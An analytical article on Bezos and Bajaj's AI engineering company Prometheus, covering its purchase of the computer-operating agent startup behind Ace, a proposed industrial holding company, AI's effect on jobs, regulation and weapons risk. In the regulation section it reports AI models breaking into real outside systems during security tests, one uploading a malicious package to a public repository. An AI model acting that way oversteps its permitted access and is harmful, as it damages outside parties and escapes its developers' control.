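Ace worked through the same screen, mouse and keyboard that a person would use. In the sample code that General Agents published for developers, a user gives an instruction in words, the program captures the screen, and the model chooses an action, such as a click. The program carries out the action, captures the screen again and repeats the process, up to 25 times in the example. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025) describes demonstrations in which Ace edited videos, copied data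 between applications and booked accommodation. General Agents claimed that Ace beat OpenAI's rival agent, Operator, on some tasks.

The deal reportedly closed in June 2025, shortly after Ozair attended an AI event that Bajaj hosted. It became public only when WIRED reported it on November 26, which is probably why 宇航猿 dates the purchase to November. The price was not disclosed (Çıtak, 2025, *Jeff Bezos’s AI just bought an agent that can control your PC*). Both founders and a few colleagues joined Prometheus.

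Çıtak and SiliconANGLE both took the purchase as a sign that Prometheus was interested in robots. Ace used a "video-language-action" model, which turns images and written instructions into actions, and researchers mostly use such models to control robots. Bezos has since ruled robots out, and engineering software is a more likely use. An agent like Ace works through the ordinary screen, so it could revise a part and rerun the simulation in a customer's existing software, even if that software has no way for other programs to connect.

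A screen-operating agent would be most useful for older software and for moving work between programs that do not connect, because many CAD and simulation programs already accept written scripts, which are faster and more reliable than clicking through menus. The agent also needs judgment about what to do with the results. In huerne's *Ace*, a Hacker News thread, one commenter complained that searching for a trip and clicking on the first result was not "autopilot", because people compare dozens of listings, fees and locations. Choosing between engineering designs is similar but much harder.

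OpenAI's Operator did the same kind of work in 2025, so the purchase gave Prometheus little technology that its larger competitors lacked. Its main value may have been the people. PYMNTS noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew what Prometheus would do with Ace, and the founders did not mention it on CNBC.

### The proposed holding company

In early 2026, several outlets reported that Bezos and Bajaj wanted to set up a separate holding company to buy industrial businesses. Early reports put the target at tens of billions of dollars. According to *Bezos Bets on Physical-World AI with Prometheus*, Reuters reported in March that Bezos was exploring a $100 billion manufacturing fund, and Axios and GeekWire (2026) repeated the figure in June. This is the largest sum connected with Prometheus, which may never raise it. 宇航猿 writes that Bezos and Bajaj approached sovereign wealth funds,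 which invest for governments, in Singapore and the Middle East. The founders reportedly wanted to buy engineering, construction and manufacturing companies that AI was likely to disrupt.

Hoffman compared the plan to Berkshire Hathaway, the company through which Warren Buffett bought dozens of unrelated businesses. Unlike Berkshire, which mostly leaves its businesses alone, this holding company would try to change how its businesses work. According to Axios, the factories would supply data to Prometheus and presumably receive its AI tools in return. The data would improve the tools, which would make the factories more productive.

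Owning a manufacturer could also be more profitable than selling it software. Suppose a valve maker has an annual profit of $100 million and costs ten times that, $1 billion, to buy. If Prometheus's tools added $50 million to its annual profit, a software supplier might collect $10 million of that in fees. An owner would keep all $50 million, and the business would be worth $1.5 billion at the same multiple.

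The example assumes that the tools already work. Until they do, the holding company would be buying ordinary industrial businesses, with debts and aging equipment. Once the tools clearly work, sellers will want a higher price. The data may also be less useful than it seems. A factory that makes parts for other companies often holds their designs under confidentiality agreements, and buying the factory does not give the new owner the right to train AI on those designs. Many plants also barely record their processes, as Bezos has pointed out, so the new owner would have to install sensors and wait for data to accumulate.

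### From buying companies to investing in customers

In June, Bezos and Bajaj declined to discuss the plan with Axios and Hoffman. On CNBC that month, Faber asked Bezos whether Prometheus would buy companies and whether it would use a separate vehicle to do so. Bezos said "we may buy parts of companies" that could benefit from the technology, and then help them improve their manufacturing. He did not say which entity would own them. When Faber compared the idea to private equity, Bezos said he was not sure he would frame it that way and that the plan was still in progress.

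By November, he was giving priority to customers. According to 宇航猿, he said that the market for physical manufacturing was worth tens of trillions of dollars, and that Prometheus could not be a "walled garden" and would have to work with thousands of outside companies. He said it would also invest in some of the traditional companies that used its tools and share in their growth.

The two statements are compatible, since buying part of a company and investing in it can be the same thing. But the emphasis changed from companies that Prometheus might buy and improve to customers in which it might also hold a stake. This is more modest than the reported plan to take over industrial giants or, as Hoffman wrote, build competitors to them from scratch. Bezos may have scaled the plan back, or he may have described only the part customers would like. In the accounts of his November remarks, he does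 not say whether the $100 billion effort is continuing.

The answer matters to customers. If Prometheus or its holding company owned part of a valve maker, a competing valve maker that used Prometheus's tools would have to enter its unreleased designs into them. It might fear that its rival would learn from those designs, or would get new versions of the tools earlier or more cheaply. A minority stake would pose less risk than full ownership, but Prometheus would still profit when the customer it partly owned beat the other.

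Amazon has faced the same problem because it sells its own products alongside those of independent merchants, whose sales data it can see. The European Commission investigated whether Amazon used that data to compete with them, and in December 2022 the company promised not to use merchants' non-public data in its own retail business. Customers sometimes accept such conflicts when the service is good enough. Netflix, for example, has long run on Amazon's cloud while competing with Amazon's Prime Video. But Netflix can move to another cloud provider, while a manufacturer that had built its design process around Prometheus might find it much harder to leave.

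Prometheus could reassure customers by keeping each one's data out of the models that others use and letting outside auditors check this. Training the basic models on synthetic data, as Bajaj says the company does, would also help, but it weakens the case for the holding company. If Prometheus can train good models without data from real factories, it has less reason to own factories, and buying them would put off some of the thousands of customers that Bezos says it needs.

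## What Bezos and Bajaj say about jobs, regulation and the risks of AI

Bezos and Bajaj argue that faster engineering would make society richer and create jobs. Bezos made the argument more fully in an interview with CNBC (2026) on May 20, 2026, and repeated much of it on June 11. He said that invention is the root of "civilizational wealth," and that the plow and the steam engine each made everyone wealthier. He argued that people will invent more if Prometheus makes it cheaper to turn an idea into an object. In June he guessed that 99.9% of the time people's ideas never leave their heads, because they are too hard to carry out.

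In the June interview with CNBC, David Faber asked whether everyone would share in the rewards. Bezos replied that "they can't help but be shared that way" and cited penicillin, solar cells and the iPhone. These examples show how consumers benefit from inventions, but they are weaker evidence about incomes. A cheaper phone is little help to a worker whose factory has closed. Americans have had penicillin and iPhones for years, yet Bezos himself said in May that the United States had become "a tale of two economies", in which many people struggle to pay for rent and groceries.

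In the May interview, Andrew Ross Sorkin raised universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Bezos proposed instead to stop taxing the lower-earning half of the population, who he said pay only 3% of all taxes. The tax cut would help the nurse on $75,000 a year whom he used as his example, but it would do almost nothing for someone who had lost a job to AI and had no wages to tax.

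Bezos is similarly relaxed about the boom in AI investment. In October 2025, he called it an industrial bubble and compared it to the biotechnology bubble of the 1990s. Many companies failed then, but society kept the drugs they developed, and he expected the benefits of AI to be "gigantic", according to Goldman (2025), in *Jeff Bezos is putting $6.2 billion*. He told Sorkin that people shouldn't worry even if AI turns out to be a bubble, because the good ideas will pay for the losers.

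That may be true for society as a whole, but an investor who owns only failed companies still loses money. The biotechnology comparison also works best for inventions that remain useful after the companies behind them are gone. Other firms can make a drug once its patent expires. A failed AI company would leave behind processors that lose much of their value within a few years, and models and data that a buyer might keep private.

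### The prediction of a labor shortage

Bezos expects AI to create a labor shortage, while many people expect it to leave workers without jobs. He predicted the shortage in both CNBC interviews and again on June 17 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, where he said he "totally" disagreed that AI would make humans redundant (Gioino, 2026, *AI is going to create a labor shortage*).

Part of Bezos's reasoning is that people will choose to work less. He thinks AI will make food, housing construction and other basics cheaper, so some couples will live on one income and others will give up overtime. This depends on housing costs falling, since housing is most families' largest expense. In the same interview, he blamed high rents on zoning and slow permits. He suggested that AI could decide a permit application in ten seconds, but a faster system would still have to reject an apartment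 building where zoning forbids one.

This kind of labor shortage could also exist alongside a lot of hardship. Some people would leave work because they could afford to, while others would lose jobs they needed and lack the skills to fill the vacancies. When Sorkin asked whether there would be a transition cost, Bezos didn't answer and talked about building permits instead.

Bezos also argues that there will be more work to do. At VivaTech he said that humans have "endless" things they want to do and that AI will lower the barriers. Bajaj predicted on CNBC that "we will have more engineers" and more manufacturing jobs too, because invention creates jobs. He conceded that factories had already automated much of their work. He told Axios that physical creation is far slower than human imagination, so making it easier would bring more people into invention.

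Bezos compared AI to a bulldozer given to a software engineer who has been digging a basement with a shovel, and said the engineer "should be so happy". The bulldozer certainly benefits the homeowner, but each basement then needs fewer diggers, so whether diggers as a group have more work depends on how many more basements people order.

### How many engineers would still have work

Bezos described to Hoffman a hundredfold saving in labor, with ten engineers working for one year instead of 100 working for ten. If nothing else changed, that would leave 99% of the engineers without work.

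But cheaper projects would attract more customers. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, written here as *e*. If the price of a project falls a hundredfold, along with the labor it needs, and *e* is the same at every price, customers order 100^*e* times as many projects. Each needs a hundredth of the labor, so employment changes by a factor of 100^*e* ÷ 100, or 100^(*e* − 1).

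| Price elasticity *e* | Projects compared with now | Engineers compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as many | One-tenth |
| 1 | 100 times as many | The same number |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as many | 10 times as many |

The founders' prediction therefore holds only if the elasticity is above 1, which Bezos seems to assume. 宇航猿 reports that he said in June that cutting the cost of invention to a tenth would create more than ten times as many new opportunities. He may be right, but that report includes no measurements to support the figure.

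The calculation is also too favorable for most existing products, because customers pay for a whole engine or phone, not just its engineering. Suppose engineering accounts for 10% of a product's price, and materials, factory work and everything else for the rest. Cutting the cost of engineering a hundredfold then lowers the price by only 9.9%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 17%. If the number of engineering projects rises by the same 17%, engineering employment on existing products falls to about 1.2% of its former level (1.17 ÷ 100). The number of projects may rise by less, because a manufacturer can usually sell 17% more of the same engine without designing another one.

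So the prediction depends on wholly new products, which is essentially the founders' reply. This is sensible, because cheaper engineering lets a company break even on fewer sales. If a machine costs $100 million to engineer and earns its maker $1,000 per sale before that cost, the maker has to sell 100,000 machines to break even. If the engineering costs $1 million, 1,000 sales are enough, so it becomes worthwhile to design equipment for a crop that few farmers grow or a disability that few people have. Hoffman makes a related point, citing a PwC estimate that most of AI's contribution to economic growth by 2030 will come from people consuming more, including new kinds of goods, with less coming from productivity. But that is a forecast of output, and it does not settle how many people would produce it.

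To keep all of today's engineers busy after a hundredfold saving, companies would need to start about 100 projects for every one they start now. Nearly all would have to be for products that would not otherwise exist, and each would still need materials, a production line and buyers, however little engineering it required.

The history of weaving is somewhat encouraging. The economist James Bessen has shown that machines eliminated about 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of weavers grew. People had owned very little clothing and bought far more when it became cheap. Textile employment fell later, once further price cuts no longer increased sales as much. Most people probably own less custom-engineered equipment than they would like, so engineering could be at an early stage of the same process. But weaving changed over many decades,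 which gave workers time to adjust, whereas Bezos expects very significant progress within about ten years.

A hundredfold saving is also an extreme case. If physical tests and certification still take years, engineers will have to run them, and labor per project will fall by much less. Those delays would hold back the new products that Bezos and Bajaj hope for, but they would also protect existing jobs. With a tenfold saving, employment would stay level if the number of projects grew tenfold.

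### Evidence from the labor market

Prometheus has nothing on sale, so it can't yet have affected employment much. The available evidence is about AI in general, mostly LLMs used in offices and software companies, and does not show that AI has caused a labor shortage.

Gioino contrasted Bezos's prediction with discouraging figures. Technology companies had laid off more than 115,000 people in the first five months of 2026, close to the total for all of 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was eliminating roughly 16,000 US jobs a month, with entry-level and young workers affected most. At that rate, AI would eliminate about 190,000 jobs a year. That is a small share of the roughly 160 million jobs in the US, but it could matter a great deal to people looking for a first job.

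Studies disagree about how far AI is responsible for the weaker job market for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy could explain part of the decline in all three countries.

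The evidence on young people is a particular problem for Bajaj's prediction. Experienced engineers developed their judgment by doing routine calculations and revising other people's drawings, work that an AI tool would probably take over first. A company could employ more senior engineers for a while and still hire too few beginners to replace them.

Accounts also differ on whether AI caused layoffs at Amazon, where Bezos is executive chairman. When Sorkin said that Amazon had laid many people off, Bezos answered, "Not because of AI." But Gioino lists Amazon among the companies that cited AI as a reason for job cuts, and 宇航猿 links tens of thousands of job losses there to chief executive Andy Jassy's push for automation. Outsiders can't easily separate AI from a company's other reasons for cutting staff. Executives' forecasts call for similar caution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,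 warned of "unusually painful" disruption to office work. Gioino writes that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman retreated from their predictions ahead of their companies' stock-market listings.

### Rules for products or rules for models

Bezos accepts some regulation of AI, but he doesn't want it too early and thinks it should apply to particular uses. In May he predicted that prices would fall if governments did not hamper the technology "with regulation too early". In June, Faber told him that Amodei had published a piece that day calling for policymakers to be more open to action and to provide safeguards. Bezos cited the safety standards for bridges, aircraft and drugs, and said governments should "regulate the application level" and not "accidentally outlaw the knife" because somebody might misuse one. He gave a ban on data centers as an example of the wrong approach.

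This approach suits much of what Prometheus wants to sell. A cracked turbine blade is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI model designed it. Aviation regulators already know how to test engines, so they can judge an engine without understanding the model. A law that imposed the same duties on every large AI model could burden a network that only predicts airflow, with no obvious gain in safety.

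It also suits Prometheus commercially. If regulators examine only the finished engine, most of the legal work falls on the engine maker. But inspectors who look at one product at a time could miss an error that many products share. If dozens of manufacturers used a model that underestimated metal fatigue, each might submit a design with the same hidden fault. Someone would have to examine the model itself to find the common cause.

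The knife comparison is an argument against a ban, but Faber had asked about safeguards. Governments could require developers to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, without outlawing it. Bezos's drug example supports such rules. The United States regulates drugs years before they go on sale, because testing them can cause harm. A company has to submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial.

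Testing AI models can cause harm too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. These break-ins happened during the developers' own testing, so rules for finished applications would not have prevented them.

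Unlike a knife, which a person has to pick up and use, these models chose their own steps. That difference could also matter for Prometheus. A neural surrogate that returns temperatures can't break into computer systems, but the company also bought a developer of computer-operating agents. If its product includes agents that can run programs and reach the internet, Prometheus would need to isolate them during testing, as other AI developers do.

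Political opinion seems to have moved toward safeguards since Bezos spoke in June. *The Tech Bros and the Pols* (Mok, 2026) describes a summit in San Francisco on December 1 where the politicians called almost in unison for regulation. Scott Kupor, a Trump administration official and vice chair of its Super Intelligence Task Force, stressed innovation but sounded open to some safeguards and to addressing safety and incident response. Mok thought most of the technology industry still did not accept that regulation was important.

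### Weapons, loss of control and safety policy

Neither founder discussed catastrophic risks from AI in the CNBC interviews. The interviewers did not ask directly about AI escaping human control. Faber came close when he said that models were already improving themselves "to a certain extent", but he was asking whether an LLM might overtake Prometheus, and Bezos answered only that question. 宇航猿 does not mention catastrophic risks either in an account of the founders' November talk.

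Bezos came closest to discussing misuse when he remarked that people sometimes misuse knives. That comparison is of limited use for a company that designs physical objects. Tools that can design a helicopter, a radio and a valve could presumably help someone design an attack drone or parts for a missile. A weapon design can be copied and built many times, so it could hurt far more people than one person with a knife. US export controls already restrict who may receive technical data on missiles and military engines, but a criminal group would not seek a regulator's approval for its drone.

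The user would still have to obtain materials and build the weapon, which is difficult. But Prometheus also wants to make building easier, by producing designs that are simple to manufacture. Military customers would raise a separate question, because they would be using the tools for weapons legally and intentionally. The company's advisers reportedly include the chief scientist for US Army ground systems and a former lawyer at the defense company Anduril, which 宇航猿 takes as a sign that Prometheus plans to enter the defense industry. Bezos and Bajaj did not tell CNBC whether they would accept weapons work or which requests their tools would block.

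Bezos and Bajaj did not describe a safety policy to CNBC, and Axios, Hoffman and 宇航猿 do not mention one. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the company has published so little and could have internal rules. Prometheus has no public users yet, but when it releases a product it will have more need of a published policy, especially one that says who may use the tools and how the company tests its agents.

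At a forum at the George W. Bush Presidential Center in April 2018, Bezos said the idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone was overhyped, but he called autonomous weapons very scary and suggested an international treaty to regulate them. He also predicted that AI would improve people's work without making them unemployable. In December 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that powerful AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

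Bezos's optimism about jobs and human survival has changed little since 2018. He did not repeat his concern about autonomous weapons in either CNBC interview. When he mentioned defense in May, he said Blue Origin was working to help the United States keep its superiority in space. He may still favor a treaty on autonomous weapons, but his position would matter more now than in 2018 because he also runs a company whose tools could design them.
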